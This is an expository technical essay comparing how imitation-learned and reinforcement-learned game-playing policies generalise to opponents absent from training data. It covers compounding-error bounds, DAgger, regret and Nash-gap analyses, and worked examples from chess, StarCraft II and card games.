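# Do imitation-learned policies generalise worse than reinforcement-learned policies to opponents absent from the demonstrations?

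## What is being compared, and what counts as generalising worse

Most programs that play games well learned through imitation learning, reinforcement learning (RL), or both. In imitation learning, a program learns from recorded games to make the moves that the players made. In RL, a program plays, and training changes it so that it wins more often. Large projects have often used one method after the other. A common argument is that imitation leaves a program less able to handle unfamiliar opponents. Its training covers only the habits of the recorded players, so it can play badly against an opponent with other habits, while a program that learned by playing to win should cope.

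The claim that imitation-learned policies generalise worse to opponents absent from the demonstrations is probably right in part. But it combines several separate causes, and calling these policies "brittle" can mean at least three things, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Policies and how they learn

In a two-player game, the players choose actions, either in turns or at the same time, and the rules determine each new position and eventually the result. In Connect Four, for example, players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns, and the first to line up four wins.

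A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what a player observes to the probabilities of its actions. Some policies are very simple. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 bots from an old programming competition, one of which throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, whatever its opponent does. A policy for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II has to choose from many more actions, about 10<sup>26</sup> at every step according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023).

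Demonstrations are recorded games by other players, human or machine. The simplest way to learn from them is behaviour cloning, which treats the records as a prediction exercise: given the position, guess what the demonstrator did. Write $s_t$ for the position at step $t$, $a_t$ for the recorded action and $\hat\mu$ for the policy in training. Behaviour cloning adjusts $\hat\mu$ to make this sum as small as possible:

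$$L = -\sum_t \log \hat\mu(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gives the action only 5%. The loss does not depend on the result of the game, so a blunder that lost the game has the same weight as the move that won it, unless someone filters the records first. Positions missing from the records add nothing to the loss, so what a cloned policy does there depends on how the network extrapolates.

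In *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (2024), for example, a new network learned to imitate ByteRL, a program that plays the card game Legends of Code and Magic. It was trained to predict ByteRL's choices from roughly 3.5 million pairs of position and action, recorded over more than 125,000 games between two copies of ByteRL. ByteRL was both the demonstrator and the opponent in every game, so all other players were absent from the demonstrations.

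RL replaces the prediction target with a reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026) compares the two approaches in the two-player card game Schnapsen. One bot learned from a fixed set of replays. The other learned from game outcomes to estimate how well each available action would turn out, and chose its actions using those estimates. The second bot won most of its matchups against a baseline program of adjustable strength.

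Offline RL is in between, because it optimises for reward but learns only from a fixed set of recorded games. Mathieu and colleagues did this with about 1.4 million human games of StarCraft II. In one of their methods, a network first learns to predict the winner from a position, and training then shifts the policy towards recorded actions that led to better positions than expected. Since offline RL and behaviour cloning can use the same records, comparing them helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of playing new games.

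In self-play, the learner's opponents are current or past versions of itself. A Connect Four policy would start by playing its own weak initial version, then face a stronger opponent each time it improved.

### Why a new opponent is a new environment

From one player's side of the board, an opponent with a fixed policy is just part of how the world responds. Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, use exactly this view: they control one agent, hold the others fixed, and apply ordinary single-agent RL. When both players see the whole position, the mathematics is short. Let $\sigma(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the opponent answers position $s$ with action $b$. The chance that the learner's action $a$ leads to a next position $s'$ is then

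$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where the last factor comes from the rules of the game. Swap $\sigma$ for a different opponent and the rules stay put, but $P_\sigma$ changes, and with it the positions that the learner will face and the value of everything it can do. In StarCraft II this is no side issue. The game engine adds only a little chance of its own, and Mathieu and colleagues name the unknown opponent policy as the main source of randomness.

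The 20/20/60 bot shows how much changing the opponent can affect a policy's score. The best response to it, meaning the policy that earns the most against that fixed opponent, is to throw rock every time. This wins 60% of throws and loses 20%, netting about 400 points over a match of 1,000 throws. Against an opponent who always throws paper, the same policy loses all 1,000.

Training by reward does not guarantee that a policy will generalise to unfamiliar opponents, as *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found. One RL agent trained only against a fixed baseline player and beat it by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1. Against a second agent, which had the same configuration but also trained through self-play, it lost by 0.7 to 14.3. The researchers had hoped that practising on varied sequences generated by its learned model of the game would prepare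 the agent for unfamiliar opponents, but they concluded that it did not. The score against the baseline could not have predicted the score against the self-play agent. However, the self-play agent may also have been a much stronger player than the baseline, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

### The argument as people made it in 2019

The usual informal argument against imitation developed around AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which learned first from human games and then by RL. Alex Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) described a long-held assumption that imitation does better when data are scarce and RL does better in the long run. Irpan's reason was that a cloned policy's small errors lead it into positions the expert seldom visited, where it makes larger errors. On this account, the policy's own errors can take it outside the demonstrations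 even without an unusual opponent.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong that November dealt more directly with the opponent. It followed orthonormal's post *AlphaStar*, which rated the program as impressive RL but weak strategy. One commenter agreed that copying human games prepares a policy only for the kinds of situation that arise in those games, and added that self-play can do better because it prepares a policy for a broader set of situations.

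The same thread also discussed tricks that win quickly against anyone who doesn't know the answer and lose badly to anyone who does. Serious players know the answer, so they don't try these tricks on each other, and both the tricks and their refutations disappear from the records. One example is the four-move checkmate that beginners try in chess. A collection of grandmaster games would show a policy little about how to defend against it. Matchmaking makes such games even rarer in the data. Mathieu and colleagues note that their StarCraft II replays come from an online system that pairs players of similar rating, and they kept only games by roughly the top fifth of players. Such a collection lacks games in which a strong player answers a weak player's unsound gambit.

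How much follows from this depends on how well a network plays in positions it did not train on, and people in the thread disagreed about that. Paul Christiano, whom the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, credits with the objection, thought that the kind of reasoning orthonormal found missing was one more computation that training could find. In the same comment, he asked whether anyone really believed that the policy of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero could play only those parts of the game it had visited in training. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that no one has seen before, and good policies can still play from there. So "kinds of situation" has to mean something looser than "positions", but nobody in the thread specified how much looser.

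Irpan also suggested that a very large collection of games by players of every level might contain enough mistakes, and enough recoveries from them, to teach a cloned policy what to do when things go wrong. On this view, the problem comes more from narrow demonstrations than from imitation itself.

orthonormal applied the argument to RL, writing that AlphaStar had no decent response to strategies that had not evolved in its own training. A commenter made a similar point about AlphaGo Zero, which trained only on situations that came up in its own games. Self-play records are larger than sets of demonstrations and change as the learner changes, but they don't cover every situation either.

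*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) makes the argument more exact. It describes a two-stage attack on a cloned Connect Four policy, in which the opponent first forces the game outside the data, which may cause mistakes, and then plays the winning moves. The paper's opponents include a series based on a solver, a program that calculates the value of every move. These opponents choose moves at random, weighted towards those the solver rates highest, and raising a "temperature" setting from 1 to 5 weakens the weighting. They range from fairly competent to fairly erratic, and an erratic opponent can take the game outside the data by chance.

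### Strength, drop and worst case

Comparing how well a cloned policy and an RL policy generalise requires two panels of opponents, one familiar from training and one held out. A held-out opponent is one whose play appears in neither the demonstrations nor the policy's own training games. The measure of generalisation could then be the average result against the held-out panel, the drop in average result from the familiar panel to the held-out one, or the worst result against any single opponent.

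People slide between the first two all the time. Here are some invented win rates:

| | Familiar A | Familiar B | Held-out C | Held-out D | Familiar average | Held-out average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 50% | 46% | 42% | 38% | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| RL policy | 90% | 86% | 66% | 58% | 88% | 62% | 26 points |

The RL policy does better than the imitation policy against every opponent in the table, including both held-out ones, so it is the better choice for playing D. But its performance drops more than three times as much when the opponents change. "RL copes better with new opponents" is therefore true of these numbers if it means that RL wins more against them, but false if it means that RL's performance drops less. Many experiments report only the held-out results, so they can't show which policy's performance dropped less.

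A small drop alone is weak evidence that a policy generalises well, because a weak policy already scores poorly against familiar opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a player who throws at random averages zero against every opponent, familiar or not, so its drop is zero.

The size of a drop also depends on the scale. In percentage points, a fall from 98% to 93% is smaller than a fall from 50% to 43%. On the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, the first is a loss of about 227 points and the second about 49. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim about which policy dropped further should hold on both, or at least be reported with the scale used.

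The held-out opponents may also be better players. In the Schnapsen experiments, one version of the RL bot fell from 58.89% to 56.39% when its opponent moved to a stronger setting, while another fell from 55.47% to 48.60%, a drop nearly three times as large even though both are RL policies. Some of each drop must reflect the harder opponent, which would have lowered any policy's score.

Lanctot and colleagues controlled for differences in how hard the opponents are. They trained an RL agent against all 43 of their bots, and it averaged about 220 points per match. They then trained against 33 bots and tested on the 10 left out, repeating this for 50 different choices of the ten. The average against the left-out bots was 120 to 130 points. Over that many splits, the left-out bots should be about as hard as the rest, so most of the 90 to 100 point drop is due to unfamiliarity. Keeping more than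 half of its score against bots it had never met shows meaningful generalisation, though the agent still lost over 40%. To compare imitation learning with RL, we would need the same figure for a cloned policy on the same splits.

A policy's worst case depends on which opponents are allowed to attack it. The strict measure is exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against the policy than it would in equilibrium play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw at random, so a random player is unexploitable even though it is useless for winning. Computing a true best response is infeasible in most games, so researchers either take the most damaging member of a panel or train a new opponent to attack the policy. Panels tend to underestimate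 the worst case. Across the 43 bots, the most damaging opponent in the panel inflicted on average about three quarters of the damage that Lanctot and colleagues got by training attackers.

Mathieu and colleagues report a panel version for StarCraft II, which they call "robustness". They define it as one minus the lowest win rate against any reference agent, but they report 100% for the strongest agent and 3% for the game's built-in bot, so their figures appear to be the lowest win rate itself. The panel consists of that bot and six agents that all learned from the same human replays. It is a sensible yardstick for strength but provides little evidence about performance against opponents who play unlike the replays.

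Agents that are evenly matched head to head can still differ in their worst-case results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which uses the same card game as ByteRL, reports agents that were nearly level against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the study did only one such training run per agent. The choice of test opponents can also reverse a ranking. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), another card-game study, the same training recipe ranked first against each of four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written bot and two large language models) but near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents.

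### Absent from the records, but not from training

An opponent absent from the demonstrations is new to a purely cloned policy, which trained only on those demonstrations, but an RL policy may have trained against that opponent hundreds of times.

AlphaStar, for example, trained against "exploiters", agents meant to expose the main agent's flaws rather than to beat every opponent (DeepMind, 2019). Suppose an exploiter finds an early rush that no human in the replays tried, and the main agent loses to it until it learns the defence. The main agent then beats a human who uses the same rush and is absent from the demonstrations. It would be odd to call this generalisation, because the agent had already practised against that attack.

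During training, an RL agent can meet opponents that are absent from the demonstrations. Someone choosing a training method for a tournament can count this as an advantage of RL, but someone asking whether learning from reward produces skill that transfers better has to remove those opponents from the test. Papoudakis and Albrecht formally require that the training and test sets of opponents not overlap. For a fair comparison with imitation, the test set must exclude both the opponents in the demonstrations and the RL agent's training partners.

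It is hard to verify that an opponent was absent from self-play training, because the training involves a huge number of opponents that nobody catalogues. It is more practical to check coverage, the extent to which the training data contain the positions that a new opponent can create. Coverage is a matter of degree, and one can describe it in the same terms for imitation-learned and reinforcement-learned policies.

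RL training can also leave out opponents that human players regularly meet. According to orthonormal, the agents playing Zerg, one of StarCraft II's three races, had settled into early all-out attacks in AlphaStar's internal training, so the agents for the other two races never practised against a solid Zerg that plays for the late game. orthonormal attributes their weaker results against human Zerg players to this. This is a spectator's interpretation of replays, not an experimental result. If it is right, the RL agents were weak against a common kind of human opponent because their own training had stopped including it.

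## How a new opponent leads a cloned policy into unfamiliar positions

A cloned policy can reach positions that are not in the recorded games because it makes a mistake, or because its opponent makes a move that the recorded opponents did not. People who argue that imitation is brittle often conflate these two causes. Most of the mathematical analysis concerns the policy's own mistakes, which become rarer as it learns from more games. The policy does not control its opponent's moves, and more games by the same players may contain no examples of them.

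### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a policy learns from an expert's games, and then disagrees with the expert in a fraction $e$ of the positions that the expert reaches. A game lasts $T$ moves, and each move can cost at most 1. As long as the policy agrees with the expert, the game goes just as the expert's own game would have gone. The chance that it disagrees at least once is at most $Te$, the sum of the chances at each move. After that it may be in positions that the expert never reached. In the worst case it plays every remaining move badly, which costs at most $T$. So

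$$\text{extra cost compared with the expert} \le Te \times T = T^2e$$

Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell published this bound in 2010. For a 50-move game and a 1% error rate, it allows up to 25 extra mistakes. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the average would be 0.5 mistakes. In a 100-move game, that average would be 1 and the bound would be 100, enough for a mistake on every move.

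Mistakes really can multiply at this rate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each prediction to make the next. A slip makes the following predictions wrong too, until another slip corrects them. By the formula it gives, a 1% error rate over 50 items gives an average of about 9.4 wrong predictions.

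A cloned policy's mistakes do less harm when they can be repaired. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert plays the rest of the game. In chess, $u$ is small for a wasted move in a slow position, because a strong player can carry on almost as before, and large for losing the queen for nothing. When $u$ is small, the total harm grows only in proportion to the length of the game. But $e$ in this bound is the error rate in the positions that the policy itself reaches, which the expert's games may not include.

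DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing positions. It starts with a policy cloned from the expert's games. The clone then plays, and the expert labels each position that comes up with the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the original data, trains a new clone on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. This is still imitation and uses no reward, but the learner's own play now determines which positions the expert labels.

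Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A clone trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off. More expert laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and taught the clone little about recovering. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone would get stuck against obstacles, and more expert games did not help. Clones trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they were then trained on the expert's actions for those positions.

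Two recent papers find the same problem in language models that fix software bugs over dozens of steps. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a student model's runs differ from a stronger model's, and found that the gap grew during the run. They then let the student start each task, handed over to the stronger model at a random point, and trained the student on the stronger model's part. A smaller student trained this way solved 14% more tasks than one trained to copy the stronger model's complete runs, and a larger student solved 13% more. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a version of DAgger to beat the best alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. That alternative also trained on the student's own runs, so these gains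 do not measure how much DAgger improves on plain cloning.

DAgger has two limits in games against opponents. It needs an expert who can answer queries during training, so recorded human games alone are not enough. It also covers only the positions that arise against whoever plays in the extra rounds. If those opponents have the same habits as the recorded ones, the training data will still lack the positions that a new opponent would bring about.

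### When the length of the game stops mattering

Many people took $T^2e$ to mean that imitation must get much worse in long games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this often doesn't follow. The bound is correct for a given $e$, but $e$ can itself depend on the length of the games. If one network chooses every move, a longer game supplies more evidence about how to set that network. The usual logarithmic loss makes use of this evidence, because minimising it amounts to finding the policy under which the recorded games, taken whole, are most probable. For an expert who always plays the same action in the same position, they prove that the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

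$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded games, $R$ is the range of the total reward in one game, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses from, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of moves is nowhere in the formula. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, then $R$ is 1 whether the game lasts 20 moves or 2,000.

For the bound on the shortfall to be independent of game length, the total reward must stay within a fixed range, the policy must use the same parameters at every move, and the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. For experts who vary their moves, as human players do, the bound is still independent of length when only the result counts, but it shrinks as one over the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. If the learner can't represent the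 expert's policy, the bound can depend on length again.

Foster and colleagues tested whether clones of neural-network experts fall further short of the experts as episodes get longer. The shortfall did not grow in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beam Rider. The clones had the same architecture as the experts, so they could represent the experts' policies. The shortfall did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert. They also prove that, under the paper's conditions, consulting the expert during training brings no general improvement over cloning, though it can help enormously in particular cases. In one, the expert's opening action is very hard to imitate, but the learner can easily make up for a wrong choice on the next move. DAgger, which consults the expert during training, learns this correction in a few episodes,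 while cloning needs far more because it has to learn the opening action itself.

Cloning is harder when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a clone's error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where small disturbances die away on their own. With discrete actions, as in chess and card games, the growth is at most polynomial. The result covers any method, including offline RL, that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy with little or simple randomness. In this setting, learning from reward does not help unless the learner can also try out actions.

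Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values can keep the error's growth polynomial if the system is stable and the policy is smooth enough, as Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Robotics researchers often instead have a clone commit to several actions at once. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) found that clones choosing one action at a time almost completely failed at two simulated robot tasks, even with unlimited new demonstrations, while clones that committed to 25 actions did well. Compounding error is only one possible explanation, and they discuss evidence against it. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a policy that chooses each action from an older observation reduces compounding error just as much. Committing to several actions or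 acting on older observations would make a policy slow to react to an opponent's unexpected moves, a drawback that doesn't arise when stacking blocks.

Foster and colleagues compare the clone with the expert in the environment where the expert played. A new opponent changes that environment, so a clone can meet all their conditions and still have no guarantee against that opponent.

### When the opponent leaves the recorded positions

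Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that a clone can fail when another player changes behaviour, even if it plays exactly as the demonstrator did in every recorded position. Their learner recommends actions to a group of players, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. They construct a game with a position that never arises while everyone follows the recommendations, but that one player can reach at once by ignoring them. Even infinitely many demonstrations would not show what the expert would recommend there. A learner can therefore match the expert perfectly in the demonstrations and still give terrible advice in that position. The paper measures the resulting loss as regret.

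This follows from the loss, which is computed only on recorded positions. Two networks with the same outputs in every recorded position have the same loss, however differently they play elsewhere, so the loss does not favour the better one.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In a game where each side makes 50 moves, a cloned policy makes an error on 1% of its moves in familiar positions and 30% in unfamiliar ones. A new opponent always plays opening B, which the recorded opponents chose in only 1% of their games, too few for the clone to learn what happens after move 10.

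| | Familiar moves | Unfamiliar moves | Expected errors per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other openings | 50 × 1% | none | 0.5 |
| Opening B | 10 × 1% | 40 × 30% | 12.1 |

Expected errors rise from 0.5 to 12.1 a game, although the clone is no worse in any position than before. The example leaves out compounding, in which the clone's own errors lead it into unfamiliar positions, so the whole increase comes from the opponent's choice of opening.

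An ordinary test on recorded games held out from training would hardly reveal the problem. Since 99% of those games have other openings, the clone would average about 0.62 errors per game, or 1.2% of moves. Against the new opponent, it gets 24% of its moves wrong.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy learned, so the performance of an RL policy with the same two error rates would drop just as much if its training opponents rarely played B. To do better, it has to play unfamiliar positions more accurately or meet B more often in training. Self-play can make it meet B more often if B is a strong opening, because a learner that wins by playing B will play it more and then have to learn to answer it. If B is a weak opening that merely leads to strange positions, self-play doesn't reinforce it in this way, and the RL policy may be just as unprepared as the clone.

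Collecting more games can help if B is rare in the records, but not if the recorded players never chose it. If B appears in 1% of games, 10,000 games would contain about 100 with B, and a million would contain about 10,000, which may be plenty.

### Whom the recorded players faced, and what they knew

Matchmaking makes games between unequal players rare, and this affects more than a few beginners' traps. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict human chess moves at many skill levels. Games between players of very different strength were so rare that the researchers had to oversample them, using them in training more often than they occur. The earlier Maia networks had used only games between players of equal skill and took no account of the opponent's rating. Yet people may play more cautiously against stronger opponents and more aggressively against weaker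 ones. A policy cloned only from evenly matched games has no examples of these adjustments. Oversampling makes better use of the existing unequal games but doesn't add new ones.

Demonstrators may also know things about an opponent that the records leave out. Suppose the recorded players of a strategy game have studied their rivals. Half of these rivals defend badly against early attacks, so the players attack them early, and against the others they build up their economy. The records show the moves but not who the rivals were. From the same opening position, half the games continue with an attack and half with economic growth. A clone minimises its loss by giving each plan a probability of 50%, so it chooses the wrong plan half the time, even against the rivals in the records. Training on more games of the same kind would not change this.

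A clone can draw the wrong lesson from its own earlier moves, even when the opponent's later moves could show which plan was right. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with an experiment in which one of five levers was correct in each episode. The expert could see which lever was correct and nearly always pulled it, while the learner could see only its past pulls and some unreliable feedback after each. In the expert's records, the last lever pulled is strong evidence of which lever is correct, so the clone learned to rely on it. When the clone played for itself, it pulled its first lever at random, and under some settings it then repeated that choice indefinitely, so that even after 2,000 pulls it was right in only one episode out of five. Learners that trained on their own play did not mistake their own choices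 for the expert's, and they matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this error as a delusion, in which an agent takes its own actions as evidence about the task. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a general framework that separates hidden factors the expert can see from those it cannot. In the strategy game, a clone with this error might attack early by chance and then keep attacking, even after its scouts had found a strong defence, because early attacks in the records coincided with weak defenders. However, none of these experiments used opponents in a competitive game, and in the lever task small changes to the settings determined whether the clone failed or matched the expert.

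A new opponent may also come from a different mix of players. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that can see a factor while playing that is missing from the records of the demonstrations. If the factor affects only the reward, and its mix changes after the demonstrations, the records can be consistent with both an excellent policy and a disastrous one. RL has an advantage in that case, because a learner that receives rewards can still find the best policy. But competitive games are closer to a milder case in the same paper, where the factor affects how the environment responds and not the reward, since an opponent's habits change its replies but not the rules that decide who wins. In the milder case, imitation can succeed despite a changed mix if the learner can practise in the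 environment and the records include every kind of opponent it later meets, which rules out opponents of an entirely new kind.

### How far interpolation and varied records help

However, networks can play well in positions they have never seen, as in Go. The opening-B example assumed a 30% error rate in unfamiliar positions. If what the network learned from similar positions lowers this to 3%, the expected errors against the new opponent fall from 12.1 to 1.3. If the rate stays at 30% but the game returns to familiar positions after ten moves, the total is 3.4. The size of the problem therefore depends mostly on how well the network interpolates and how soon the game becomes familiar again, neither of which can be determined from theory or the number of recorded games.

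Park and Levine's robot clones often improved as they fitted the demonstrations more closely, even after their predictions on new demonstrations had started to get worse. Park and Levine suggest that such a clone may interpolate by finding the most similar recorded situation and following what the expert did there, which keeps it near familiar situations. They have not yet measured whether this happens. If it does, a clone should do well against a new opponent when similar-looking positions call for similar moves, and badly when a small difference, such as one undefended piece, changes the right move.

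Varied records, such as games by players of every level, can also supply many of the positions that DAgger has to collect. Irpan suggested this in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* to explain how AlphaStar's cloned policy reached the level of a Gold player, a middling rank. Irpan had not expected imitation to work at all, because a StarCraft game contains thousands of decisions. Irpan had noticed something similar in robotics, where adding a little random exploration to the data for a grasping task produced much stronger policies.

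Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert recovers from disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also reports large gains from deliberately exploring while collecting demonstrations. In the lever experiment, the clone succeeded under a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the demonstrations then showed more of what follows a wrong choice. The failures in Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. fit this pattern, because the extra data there came from an expert who kept doing the same thing.

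Adding weaker players' games can fill gaps in coverage, but it can also lower the standard of play because the clone copies their blunders too. The recorded players also vary only in the ways that people tend to vary. A million games by players of every level may include hundreds of different mistakes in a popular opening but no reply to a program whose moves no human would consider.

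## What has been proved about imitation against opponents who deviate

Since 2024, several papers have worked out how much a cloned policy can lose when another player departs from its behaviour in the demonstrations. In the worst case, the policy can lose almost everything, however many games it learned from, unless those games include the positions the other player can bring about. Offline RL needs a similar condition. According to these theorems, the advantage therefore lies with learners that play new games and get useful feedback on them, either a reward or an expert's advice.

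### Two measures of a copy's shortfall

The usual test of a clone lets everyone play as in the data and compares the results with the expert's. Tang and colleagues, whose learner recommends actions to a group of players, call the difference the value gap. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be player $i$'s expected total reward when everyone follows the learner's policy $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert's policy. Then

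$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The value gap ignores what a player could gain by doing something else, which is what regret measures. Write $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ for player $i$'s reward when that player alone changes its actions by some rule $\phi$ and everyone else keeps to $\sigma$:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_\phi \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

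The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. If the expert plays a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating, so the expert's regret is zero and the regret gap equals the learner's regret. For two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, most of the papers use the Nash gap, which is the sum of the exploitability of the two players' policies.

In rock-paper-scissors, the two measures can give completely different results. Suppose the experts throw at random, while the learner has player 1 always throw rock and player 2 throw at random. Player 1 still averages zero, as in the experts' games, so the value gap is zero, but a player 2 who switches to paper wins every throw.

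Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap and the value gap are equal when there is only one player, because no one else can deviate. We can therefore conclude little about new opponents from guarantees for single-agent cloning, such as the one by Foster and colleagues.

What a deviating player gains against the learner splits into three parts:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma) = \underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)}_{\text{learner vs expert, under deviation}} + \underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain against the expert}} + \underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{ordinary shortfall}}$$

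Better cloning reduces the ordinary shortfall. The gain from deviating against the expert depends only on the expert, and is never positive if the expert plays an equilibrium. The remaining part is the difference between the learner's and the expert's results when each faces the deviation. The demonstrations may contain no information about this part, because they show how the expert plays while everyone else behaves as usual.

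### A game that a perfect copy gets wrong

Tang and colleagues prove that this part can be as large as the game allows, even if the learner visits every position and takes every action exactly as often as the expert. Their example is a game of $H$ moves for two players who share a reward. Each player chooses among actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, but the choices matter only in positions $s_0$ and $s_1$.

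| Position | Choices (player 1, player 2) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a_1, a_1$: expert and learner agree | A path that pays nothing |
| $s_0$ | $a_2, a_1$: player 1 deviates | Position $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ | $a_3, a_3$: the expert's advice | No reward, and neither player can change that alone |
| $s_1$ | $a_1, a_1$: the learner's advice | No reward, unless player 1 deviates |
| $s_1$ | $a_2, a_1$: player 1 deviates again | A path that pays 1 per move for $H-2$ moves |

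The game starts in $s_0$. While both players follow the advice, they never reach $s_1$, so the learner's different advice there affects no statistic and the value gap is zero. But if player 1 switches to $a_2$ in both positions, they gain $H-2$ against the learner's advice, or 48 in a 50-move game, and nothing against the expert's.

This example is weaker evidence about opponents than it looks, because the players share the reward, so player 1's deviation also benefits player 2. The learner has high regret because one player can gain by deviating alone from its advice, and no opponent beats it. Only a competitive game can show that an opponent can exploit a perfect copy.

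### How the records limit the loss

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, studied two-player zero-sum games and asked how many recorded games a clone needs. Their demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, $\mu^E$ for player 1 and $\nu^E$ for player 2, and cloning produces the policies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Nash gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) \le C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A_{\max}|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

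- $N$ is the number of recorded games.
- $|S|$ is the number of positions, and $|A_{\max}|$ is the number of actions available to whichever player has more.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which here sets the length of the game. On average, a game lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ moves, so $\gamma = 0.98$ means about 50. Each move pays between −1 and 1.
- $C$ is the deviation coefficient, which measures how far an exploiting opponent shifts the game away from the recorded positions.

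To define $C$, let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be how often position $s$ arises when $\mu$ plays $\nu$. Take the opponent who does best against the clone $\hat\mu$, and let that opponent play the expert $\mu^E$ instead. For each position, divide its frequency in those games by its frequency in the recorded ones, and keep the largest ratio. Doing the same for the other side and adding the two gives

$$C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) = \max_{\nu \in \text{br}(\hat\mu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu^E,\nu}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)} + \max_{\mu \in \text{br}(\hat\nu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu,\nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}$$

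where $\text{br}$ stands for the set of best responses. In the opening-B example, the recorded opponents chose B in 1% of games and the new opponent always does, so the ratio for the position just after B is $1/0.01 = 100$. If nobody in the records ever played B, the ratio is infinite and the bound promises nothing.

The bound shows that more recorded games help in proportion to the square root of $N$, and that this help can disappear when opponents deviate from recorded play. Its numerical values are not useful, as a tiny game with 1,000 positions, ten actions and about 50 moves illustrates. If the exploiting opponents reach no position more often than the recorded ones did, $C$ has its smallest possible value, 2. Even then, the formula requires about 1.8 quadrillion recorded games to guarantee a Nash gap below 1, when the largest conceivable gap is 100. Real clones learn from far fewer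 games, so the bound must be very loose.

### When unlimited data do not help

An infinite coefficient makes the upper bound useless, but doesn't by itself prove that a clone will lose. In the same paper, Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from fixed demonstrations, there is a zero-sum game with an infinite coefficient where the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data. In a 50-move game, that is 50 points.

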